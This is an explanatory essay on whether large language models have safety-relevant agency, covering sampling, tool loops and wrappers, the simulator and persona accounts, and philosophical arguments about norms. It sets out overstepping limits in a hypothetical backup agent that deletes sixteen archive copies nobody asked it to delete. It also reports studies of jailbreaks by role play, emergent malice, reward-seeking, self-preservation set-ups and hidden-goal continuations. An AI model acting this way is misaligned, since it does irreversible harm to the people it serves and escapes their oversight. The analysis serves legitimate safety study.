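# Do large language models have agency in the sense that matters for safety? Run-time decisions, tool use and wrapper code

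## How a language model becomes part of a system that acts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models. Companies now also build them into software that runs commands, edits files and sends emails, which they sell as "AI agents". Philosophers and computer scientists use the word "agency" for the capacity to act, usually in pursuit of a goal, and they disagree about whether a language model has it. The dispute matters for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. A system that works out its own steps to an outcome can do damage that nobody asked for, and how to fix the problem depends on whether the behaviour comes from the model or from the software around it.

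### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. Software gives each token an index number, then replaces that number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network's layers then transform the embeddings using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. One such computation from input to output is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary.

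A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Where uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four: "all", "the", "your" and "that", with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At 0.5 the leading word rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At 10 the four are almost level, between 0.27 and 0.23. Temperature stretches or shrinks the gaps and never changes the order.

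The sampler, which is ordinary code outside the network, then picks one token. It can pick the most probable token every time, which tends to give repetitive text, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. Users cannot always control how random the choice is. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature setting allowed for that model, one of Anthropic's recent ones.

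A run-time decision, in the sense that matters here, is a selection among represented alternatives that depends on what each would lead to. The sampler doesn't make such decisions, because it makes a weighted random draw that takes no account of where a token would lead. If a language model makes any, they must happen in the forward passes, either within a single pass or across many passes through the text they produce. This is clearest at a temperature near zero, where the network alone determines every word.

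The context window limits how much text the model can process in each run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, defines it as the maximum number of tokens for one call to the model, including both input and output. Anthropic's support page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. A fact that is in neither the window nor the weights does not affect the model's output.

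### Training and run time

The weights come from several stages of training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token in enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights to make the correct token more probable. The resulting model continues text, which is not the same as following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early case in which a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old continued with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one.

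A later stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. Developers set tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and adjust the weights to make rewarded outputs more probable. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the skill of current agents to this kind of training, which improves multi-step planning and tool use. Anthropic says in its developer guide *How tool use works* that it optimised its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools.

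After reinforcement learning, a language model's token probabilities are no longer simply estimates of what a human author would have written next. They also reflect what earned reward. Jurafsky and Martin make a common remark when they write that answering questions, following instructions and training are all "just predicting tokens". This is right about the mechanism but doesn't specify what the training has selected for.

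Run time is the period when people use the trained model. The weights stay fixed during this period, while the text in the context window and the network's internal activity in response to it change. Whatever the model has picked up from a conversation disappears when the conversation ends. Continuity from one step to the next therefore comes mostly from software that feeds the earlier text back in. According to Bolin, OpenAI's Codex sends the entire conversation again with each request.

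### The tool loop

That software is called the wrapper, harness or scaffold, and it includes all the code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, stores memory and decides when to stop. A tool call is model output in a fixed format, such as a tool's name followed by a file path, that other software executes as an action. According to Anthropic, the model never runs anything on its own. It can describe sending an email, but a tool has to send it. Jurafsky and Martin write that the only technical difference between a chatbot and an agent is that the agent's model can also generate actions.

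The whole arrangement fits in a few lines:

```
input = instructions + list of tools + request   # build the input
repeat:
    output = run_model(input)                    # run the model
    input  = input + output
    call   = parse(output)                       # look for a tool call
    if no call, or too many steps:
        show output to the user and stop
    result = execute(call)                       # other software acts
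    input  = input + result                      # append, then repeat
```

Only the line that runs the model uses the neural network. The loop normally ends when the model replies without a tool call, though the wrapper can also stop it at a limit. The model may make hundreds of tool calls between the request and that last reply, according to Bolin, and when the text grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. The wrapper therefore controls what the model receives at every step and what happens to its output.

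### A worked example: the failing backup

Suppose an office's nightly backup has failed three times in a row, and an employee asks a language model in a chat window to stop the failures. With no tools connected, the model produces advice. It might suggest checking the free space on the disk, then the password, then the time limit. The chat program displays this advice, and the server stays as it was unless somebody acts on it.

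Now put the same model, with the same weights and the same request, inside a tool loop. A run might go as follows.

| Step | What the model computes | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the configuration file | A tool call with the file's name | Opens the file and appends its text, which includes a setting to keep the last 30 copies |
| 2. Draft an email | A tool call with a message to the administrator, asking whether the office needs all 30 copies | Saves the message as a draft for a person to send, and appends "draft saved" |
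| 3. Call an API (an interface through which programs query one another) | A tool call asking the storage service for the free space | Sends the query with the office's credentials and appends the answer: the disk is full |
| 4. Change a setting | A tool call that replaces 30 with 14 and starts a trial backup | Writes the new value and starts the backup program, which deletes the 16 oldest copies |
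| 5. Read the new log | A tool call for the log, then, once the log is in the input, a closing message with no tool call | Opens the log, appends its text ("backup completed"), shows the closing message and stops |

The right-hand column contains every action that affects the office's machines, and the left-hand column contains every choice of what to try next. The employee never mentioned old copies, but sixteen of them are gone, and the question to the administrator is still in the drafts folder.

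A different wrapper would have prevented this without any change to the model. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's guide to such systems, says that coding agents like Claude Code ask the user by default to approve almost every command. They also offer a mode that approves everything automatically, which Willison calls dangerous but also key to the most productive results. With approvals on, step 4 would not have run until the user approved it.

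In control theory, the study of feedback, the chat window is an open loop because the effects of the model's output do not return to it as input. The model gives its advice and receives nothing back about the server. The five steps of the tool loop above form a closed loop, in which the effects of an output return as input and can change the next output. The model received the text of the log, and a second failure recorded there could have led to a different repair.

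A person can give a model feedback by trying its advice and typing in what happened. A tool loop returns results to the model without that person. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a real example from ReAct, an early design for tool loops, in which a model had to answer a question about a media program called Front Row. Its first search for the name found no match but returned a list of similar titles. The model then searched for "Front Row (software)", a title from that list, which led to the answer.

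### Which kind of agency matters for safety

Whether the backup system has agency depends on what "agency" means. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* distinguishes five dimensions of agency on which a system can score high or low.

Goal-directedness has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict or understand what it does. A chess program has a goal in this sense, unlike a pocket calculator. The strong form requires the system to represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to select the action with the highest expected value. Dung contrasts this with habitual control, where a system has learned which actions tend to go well in which situations and does not represent the outcomes at all. In the backup run, the model may have made the call to check free space because it represented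 a full disk as an obstacle, or because such calls often followed such requests in training, and the log would look the same in either case.

On Dung's account, autonomy is the ability to start and continue activity without someone's deliberate intervention, and a system has more of it the more it relies on learning rather than on what its designer built in. Dung observes that ChatGPT does nothing until it receives a prompt. Direct impact, which Dung calls "efficacy", is the ability to affect the world without an intermediary. It is lowest where a person must carry out every step, higher where a person only supervises, and highest where no person is involved. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, which requires a learned sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can be worth reaching for the sake of another. The last dimension is acting for reasons.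 Dung holds that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. This is a high bar, and Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without meeting it.

Dung argues that a system needs some goal-directedness to have any of the other four properties, which can vary independently. Dung links goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact and planning to the danger that an AI system might gather power against people's interests. It is unclear how the fifth property, reflection on goals, affects this danger, since a system that reflects on its goals might be harder to predict or might be less prone to seek power. A system with a low score could still be unsafe. Even if it can only produce text, it could do harm by deceiving its readers, or someone could use it to do harm. Dung presents all of this as controversial.

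A wrapper can change some of the listed properties without any change to the model's weights. In the backup example, connecting the tools immediately increased the system's direct impact, and a timer that sent the request every night would increase its autonomy. Planning is harder to add through the wrapper. Reid and colleagues call the surrounding software necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, because performance also depends on what the model can do.

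In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) divide agency more finely, into seven capacities, and list separately the capacities to represent possible behaviours, to assign expected values to them, and to select one on that or some other basis. They also note that people still set the end goals of most AI systems, so the system's remaining freedom lies in its sub-goals and plans. The copies were lost because of a sub-goal, since the employee set the goal and the system arrived at shortening the archive as a means to it.

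For questions of safety, a narrower notion of agency is enough, namely a system's capacity to steer outcomes across varied circumstances in ways no person specified step by step. A script that restarts the backup after each failure has almost none of this capacity, because its author wrote its one fixed response in advance. A tool loop that frees space when the disk is full, but would renew the password if that had expired instead, has some. The capacity comes in degrees, and a system can have it whether its goals are its own or someone else's.

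This definition does not mention consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Dung deliberately separates agency from consciousness because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and a concept of agency that depended on it would be just as contested. The sixteen copies are gone whether or not the system experienced anything when it deleted them. Blame is also a separate question, which depends on who could have known better and who owed care to whom. It may well fall on the person who switched off the approvals, regardless of how much steering the system did.

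People still disagree about where the agency lies, if there is any, and four positions give different accounts of the backup run. Some hold that the model is a simulator, which produces the behaviour of many possible characters, here a diligent technician, without sharing any of their goals. Others reserve agency for beings with norms and commitments of their own, which they think a language model lacks however well its outputs serve somebody's purpose. A third group counts something as an agent if people can best predict its behaviour by attributing goals to it. On this view, the backup system is an agent if people can predict its next step better by assuming "it is trying to get the backup to run" than by using any other description. A fourth group identifies the agent with the model and its wrapper together, arguing that neither alone could have read the file, changed the setting and checked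 the log.

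## The view that the model simulates agents without being one

The technician in the backup run seems to want the backups to work. People who call the model a simulator accept that description of the technician but deny that it applies to the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes the idea from a 2022 online forum essay by someone who had spent many hours generating text with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Both works are mainly about base models, which have only been pretrained.

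### One set of weights, many characters

A base model can continue a prosecutor's speech and, with the same weights, the defence lawyer's reply. It can also continue a scene in which both appear, or give one of them bad luck because stories often go that way. When the scene changes, the characters disappear and the model continues with whatever text comes next. The forum essay's author argues that none of this looks like the work of something with its own goal. The goals in the text change with the prompt, so on this view they belong to the characters, which the essay calls simulacra.

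The essay's main comparison is between the model's weights and the laws of physics, with the text so far corresponding to the situation the laws govern. Those laws govern everything that happens when a student sits an exam, but they have no stake in whether the student passes. Nobody says that the laws of physics got a question wrong, since another student can get it right under the same laws.

The essay also draws on the quantity that pretraining reduces, called the loss, which for a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

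L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss falls as these probabilities rise. The documents already exist, so a prediction can't influence the text that follows it, and nothing in the formula rewards a prediction for its effects. An agent that wanted its predictions to be right would have reason to make text easier to predict, or to stop people from switching it off. The essay's author sees no reason to expect either from a base model, because pretraining never rewarded anything of the kind. Skill at prediction doesn't commit a model to any particular aim either. It can produce characters with any goal, and foolish ones as well as clever ones, up to the limit of its own ability.

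### How a model can represent somebody's aims

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turns part of this picture into experimentally testable claims. Andreas argues that a model predicting text sometimes forms partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's writer, and that these representations affect what the model produces.

The demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten statements each, with one author per document, and trained a small network on them without author labels. A probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations, could identify the author's type from the activations at the fifth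 token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

Without that intervention, 31% of the network's documents fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the rest only an O-type author. The network as a whole therefore had no coherent set of beliefs. Andreas concludes that it is clearly not an agent that intends to communicate something, although the right internal state makes it act like one.

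Andreas finds the same pattern in earlier work on real text. Researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit whose activation predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was good or bad. When they held the unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews. In both experiments, something like an author's attitude in the network shaped its output. A run-time decision requires more than such an attitude, and neither experiment tested for one.

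### Role play without a fixed part

Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing the part that its prompt sets out. They compare it to an improviser more than to an actor with a script, because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters usually fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can instead make each answer consistent with the earlier ones without ever having chosen an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. They note an easy way around this, which is to have the chatbot record an object in text hidden from the user. Many current models write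 out reasoning before they reply, so they can commit to an object in this way.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot acts but doesn't act *for itself*, and that the underlying simulator has no agency. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love for them. On the role-play account, these replies followed familiar plots about rejected lovers and rogue machines and revealed no hidden personality.

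### The trained assistant as one character

Shanahan and colleagues warned that training a base model further might make the distinction between the simulator and its characters less clear. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the distinction largely holds. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training (post-training) refines one of them, the Assistant. They see a person who talks to Claude as talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates.

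This view explains why a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm humans. Someone who hides security holes in other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When researchers changed the prompts in the same examples to ask for insecure code, the wider change in behavior didn't appear, because writing such code on request isn't a sign of malice.

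Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in models' activations. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They subtracted the average across roles from the average for the models' normal replies, which gave them a direction that measures how Assistant-like a reply is. They then tested whether the direction causes behaviour by steering, which means adding it to a model's activations. Steering base models this way made them describe themselves more often as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. The direction already had a related meaning before post-training, as one would expect if post-training selects from existing characters.

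Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. The model might be a neutral engine, so that every goal is the Assistant's. It might instead contain an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to produce a character who lies, or it could learn to switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. Switching would mislead the user even though no character lied.

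Marks and colleagues report an experiment that is hard to reconcile with a purely neutral engine. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water. The text ended just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model behind it typically gave each side about 50%. A simulator of ordinary coin flips should do the same, so post-training had changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences. Other behaviour fits the neutral engine better. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about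 cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file.

### A simulated agent with real tools

Critics of the simulator view question whether a simulated agent is much safer than a real one. A sufficiently capable character could treat the model as part of its environment, behave deceptively so that the model keeps simulating it, and seek power in the outside world. Getting past the model would probably be easier for it than overcoming the obstacles outside.

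Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part, and that a user who has sent money to a swindler gains little from learning that the swindler was a character played by a chatbot. They say the distinction between playing an agent and being one then starts to look "a little moot".

A defender can reply that characters depend on text. Changing the prompt can replace a character and ending the conversation removes it, whereas a goal built into the weights would remain. This is an advantage in a chat window. But in a tool loop, the wrapper sends the earlier text back at every step, so the character that wrote the last tool call is likely to write the next one too. Knowing that characters depend on text helps people decide what to change after something goes wrong, but it does not restore the sixteen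 deleted copies.

### What "it only predicts the next token" leaves open

People often dismiss agency in language models on the grounds that they only predict the next token, and the simulator view can sound like a more careful version of this argument. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that the dismissal confuses what training rewards with what the resulting system does. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing algebra isn't thinking about either. Similarly, pretraining rewards accurate prediction but doesn't determine which algorithm the model uses to make the predictions.

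The essay's example comes from researchers at Anthropic who studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents such quantities as positions along spiral-like curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. The model learned this method of measuring and comparing for next-token prediction. The method isn't evidence of goals, but nobody could have inferred it from the training task.

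One difficulty for the simulator view is that a model might have learned to work like a human mimic, who can solve a problem with their own knowledge and then put the answer in a character's words. Some critics go further and argue that a model able to plan well for any character must contain a planner with goals of its own.

Defenders answer that pretraining would have removed any such goal that made predictions worse. Since the training documents are fixed, a bad prediction could never have made later ones easier. A separate goal could still survive if it almost never affected the output on training text, for instance because it mattered only for very rare inputs. The argument therefore makes a hidden planner less likely in a base model but doesn't rule it out, and it depends entirely on the documents being fixed.

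### Whether reinforcement learning fixes one character in place

That premise doesn't hold under reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs for their results. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this can create goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a simulated character. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level without imitating human games.

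They nonetheless expect a language model to reuse the characters it already has, because post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly show. So adapting an existing character is easier than building a new kind of agent. They report that their account seemed to predict behaviour no worse in 2025 than before, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year. They find it plausible that the account will become less useful as post-training keeps expanding.

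If one aim came to govern the output whatever the prompt, the distinction between the model and its characters would lose most of its practical use, because changing the character would not remove the aim. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* gives one reason for concern about this. In it, more varied training makes reasoning about how to obtain reward more likely to prevail over habits that happen to earn it, and with enough variety such reasoning dominates even if it starts out very rare. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a related trend in a real model, which sided more with the grader at later stages of training.

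Current assistants' manner is still easy to shift. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI self-awareness. How close a model stayed depended mostly on the user's latest message. Harmful requests succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when the prompt also assigned a suitable role, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without one. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Their models are smaller and older than the leading assistants of 2026.

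Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift in coding work too. They collected 57 long sessions from real users of coding agents and used one of them, with 9,643 steps, to compare 23 models. At 12 points in the session, they copied it and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that normally denies having preferences might now choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for Assistant-like manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower in these tests than after meaningless filler of the same length. The change often appeared early, and a short reminder of the intended role reversed it in nearly all the models that received one. Lu and colleagues may have found different results for coding because they measured internal activations in short conversations, while Ding, Yu and colleagues judged the wording of answers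 after far longer ones.

A model can name a favourite language without changing its aims. There is less evidence on aims, and it suggests they are more stable. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that telling models to act as human participants had little effect on which goals they chose, though the effect varied by model. If aims followed the character, the models' choices should have become more like people's, unless the models were poor at imitating people. The coin-flip result also suggests stability, since the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that larger models within a family solve mathematics problems more consistently across assigned personas, but this is evidence about competence rather than aims. Tracking a model's aim through a long session with tools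 would test stability more directly.

### Whether the view lowers the risk

The simulator view is most useful for explaining why the same weights behave so differently under different prompts, and why training on a narrow task can change a model's apparent character. It also helps explain some strange failures. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

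If the Assistant accounts for all of a system's behaviour, making the system safe comes down to giving one character safe intentions and keeping it in place. Lu and colleagues tried the second part with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers they replaced the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point along it, and τ is a minimum taken from typical replies. Activations above the minimum stay the same, and the formula raises the others to it. In two models this cut harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. For the first part, Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data, and cite a study in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in pretraining led to better-behaved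 assistants.

These are reasons to think some risks are easier to manage, but they depend on the Assistant character accounting for most of the model's behavior. That assumption is more secure for the base models of 2022 than for agents that have gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Even where it holds, the model can produce every harmful character it learned from its training text, and Lu and colleagues found that harmful replies became more common as models moved away from the Assistant. An office that lets the backup system delete files is relying on the model to play the careful technician every night, and on nothing in the log or the emails it reads causing it to play a different character.

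## The view that agency requires norms and commitments of one's own

Even if post-training fixed a model's character as a careful technician, so that no log or email could bring out a different one, some philosophers would still deny that the model was an agent. They think an agent must have standards of its own, which might come from a promise it has made or from its need to stay alive, and that a language model has only the standards people gave it.

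### Keshet's argument from responsibility

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible. The argument covers systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
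3. An agent with these capacities has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither capacity, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet connects responsibility with commitment by comparing a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has taken a stance that they can later defend or disown.

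Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean a state's being about something. It is intrinsic if the state means something to whoever has it, and derived if the meaning depends on other people's interpretation. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22 °C in a colder room is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet classes the output of language models with the thermometer's reading. On this account, the backup system's message "backup completed" is about a backup only because people read it that way.

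On this view, an agent must also regard its actions as its own. A person who intends to keep a promise, for example, can later recognise whether they kept it. Keshet holds that a transformer has no single point of view from which it could endorse or disown its output.

Most of the dispute is over step 4. Keshet relies partly on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that language models are agents, but they doubt that intuitions about a person in a room hold at the scale of a language model. They estimate that a person doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand would need about 500 million years of 40-hour weeks to summarise one short essay.

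Keshet also argues that a system trained only on text defines its symbols through other symbols, with nothing to connect them to the world. The argument is less convincing for a model trained on tool use, since its rewards depended partly on what its outputs did to files and programs.

### Why a random draw is not a choice

Keshet argues that different replies to the same prompt don't show that a system is choosing between options, because randomness makes a result harder to predict without anyone having decided on it. If the backup model checks the disk first in one run and the password first in another, and only the sampler's random draw differed, then nobody decided that the order should change.

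That is correct, but it only concerns the random draw, not the network that computes the probabilities. Keshet says that the network doesn't weigh alternatives when it computes them, but the point about randomness can't establish this, and experiments are needed to test it.

Keshet also writes that training does not use sampling. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's sampled outputs. Reinforcement learning doesn't give a model commitments, but through it current models have learned from the results of their own outputs as well as from human text.

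Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some systems generate several candidate answers and select one. Keshet extends the argument to both because the same next-token process produces the steps, and because the selection usually rests on likelihood, agreement between candidates or an external score. A system might produce several explanations and keep the most common one without treating them as competing reasons. This describes systems in which outside code counts matching answers, but it fits less well when a model tries an approach, writes down a contradiction and drops the approach, all within one text. Keshet would call that statistical pattern-following too, which is true of the mechanism but doesn't show that the mechanism is insensitive to reasons.

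### Norms that come from staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros start from living things rather than responsibility. They use three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and two colleagues proposed in 2009, and illustrate them with a bacterium.

| Condition | A bacterium swimming towards sugar | A language model such as ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself | Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them | People build, run and maintain it |
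| Normativity: its need to sustain itself makes some things good or bad for it | Sugar feeds it and poison breaks it down | Developers set its training objective, and its survival doesn't depend on what it does |
| Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings | It changes course to absorb more sugar | It responds to a prompt, although its output then becomes part of its input |

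The asymmetry condition rules out events that merely happen to benefit someone. A nurse who moves a patient may be doing what the patient needs, but the movement isn't the patient's action.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models lack the individuality and normativity that agency requires. They say the output is structured by purposes because people with purposes wrote the training text, and that later training keeps it within human norms. On their account, the output's intentionality is derived from that text, and is derived a second time when the model continues from reasoning it wrote itself. They also say that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone asks. Current reasoning models often correct themselves unasked, so this evidence is out of date, though a model that corrects itself may still have nothing at stake.

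Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, divide normativity into whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria are its own. They answer no to both for language models, and see reinforcement learning as closer to what living agents do. In the backup system, the loop as a whole met only the first condition. It evaluated its results by reading the new log, but it used the employee's criterion. For safety, the ability to evaluate matters more, since a system that checks its results can keep trying regardless of who supplied the standard.

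Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models only partly fail the asymmetry condition. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. A wrapper can strengthen asymmetry by adding memory, planning and tools, which make the system more of a source of what happens next. Of the three conditions, asymmetry is the closest to the kind of agency that matters for safety.

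A wrapper might also give a model something to lose. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenLife* with six agents, each built around a language model. The agents had lasting memory, woke on a schedule and could rewrite the files that described who they were. They also had a budget, and running out of money counted as death. No agent earned enough to survive on the starting balance of $600, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of one agent's essays.

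Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created a self-sustaining system. They removed a default instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life, so they can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the prompt. The models were good at solving problems they were given, but much weaker at finding and solving the problems they needed to solve to keep running. A system can therefore be very capable at assigned tasks while doing badly at the self-maintenance that Barandiaran and Almendros require.

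### A threshold that a larger system could reach

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold that doesn't require life or consciousness. In their model, three factors always influence what an agent does. Its accessible history is what it has learned and done as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can act, which can grow, and its external environment is everything outside it. The agent's actions change all three in turn. An agent must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with, as a capuchin monkey does when it learns to crack food open with a stone and then starts trying the stone on other objects.

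Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil looked at two systems from 2023 and found part of an agent in each. Coscientist connected GPT-4 to web search, technical documentation, a code runner and laboratory equipment, and could carry out real chemistry. But it returned to its initial state after every experiment, and its set of tools was fixed. The other system was a simulated town whose characters stored their experiences, reflected on them and made plans. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, some of them changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit the model, but only inside the simulation.

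They propose combining the town's memory with Coscientist's tools and letting the system write new tools for itself. OpenLife has roughly these parts, including a process that builds missing skills, so it may already be near the threshold. If so, a wrapper could make a model that is not an agent part of a system that is, without changing the model's weights. That system would still lack what Keshet requires.

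### The replies, and Keshet's answers

Keshet's appendix answers several objections, including one based on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that a system has beliefs and desires if people can usefully predict it by assuming it does. Keshet replies that useful predictions reflect how people model a system, and do not make its supposed beliefs mean anything to the system itself.

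Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role, so any system with the right organisation has beliefs, whatever it is made of. Keshet replies that even a complex organisation isn't enough unless the states are meaningful for the system and the outputs are its own commitments. A functionalist will say that this assumes the point in dispute. Keshet offers no test for whether a state is meaningful for the system, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve.

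The compatibilist reply is easier to test by experiment. Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier causes fully determined it, as long as it came from a process that responds to reasons. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) argues that language models can meet this standard because they adjust their choices to new information. Keshet accepts the standard but argues that models fail it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour.

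*Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), by the philosopher Christian List, gives a reason to doubt that contrast. A person's behaviour can be described in terms of neurons or in terms of intentions, and the first description doesn't make the second false. List attributes free will to a system if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as pursuing goals, choosing between alternatives and controlling its actions through its goals and beliefs. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because a simpler explanation works just as well. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela applied such conditions to two agents built on language models and found that both met all three.

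If List is right, calling a process statistical doesn't settle whether it responds to reasons. One could rerun the backup case with a note in the configuration file that auditors need all 30 copies. If the model reliably left the setting alone when the note was there and changed it otherwise, it would be responding to that reason in at least a minimal sense. Keshet would still ask whether the model recognised the note *as* a reason.

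The last objection is that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models answer from incompatible moral perspectives. Leighton similarly writes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that a model told that Australia's capital is Canberra will apologise and adjust, then perhaps repeat the error in a new conversation. Leighton calls this sensitivity to norms without responsibility for meeting them. A wrapper with memory could carry the correction forward, so forgetting is weak evidence about the model. The stronger claim is that nobody in the exchange has taken on an obligation to get the answer right.

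### Steering without commitments

The backup system does not qualify as an agent on any of these accounts, yet it deleted sixteen copies that nobody had asked it to delete. It made no commitment to the office and had no stake in its own survival. The employee set its standard of success, and a prompt started the run. It kept no history from night to night and couldn't add to its tools.

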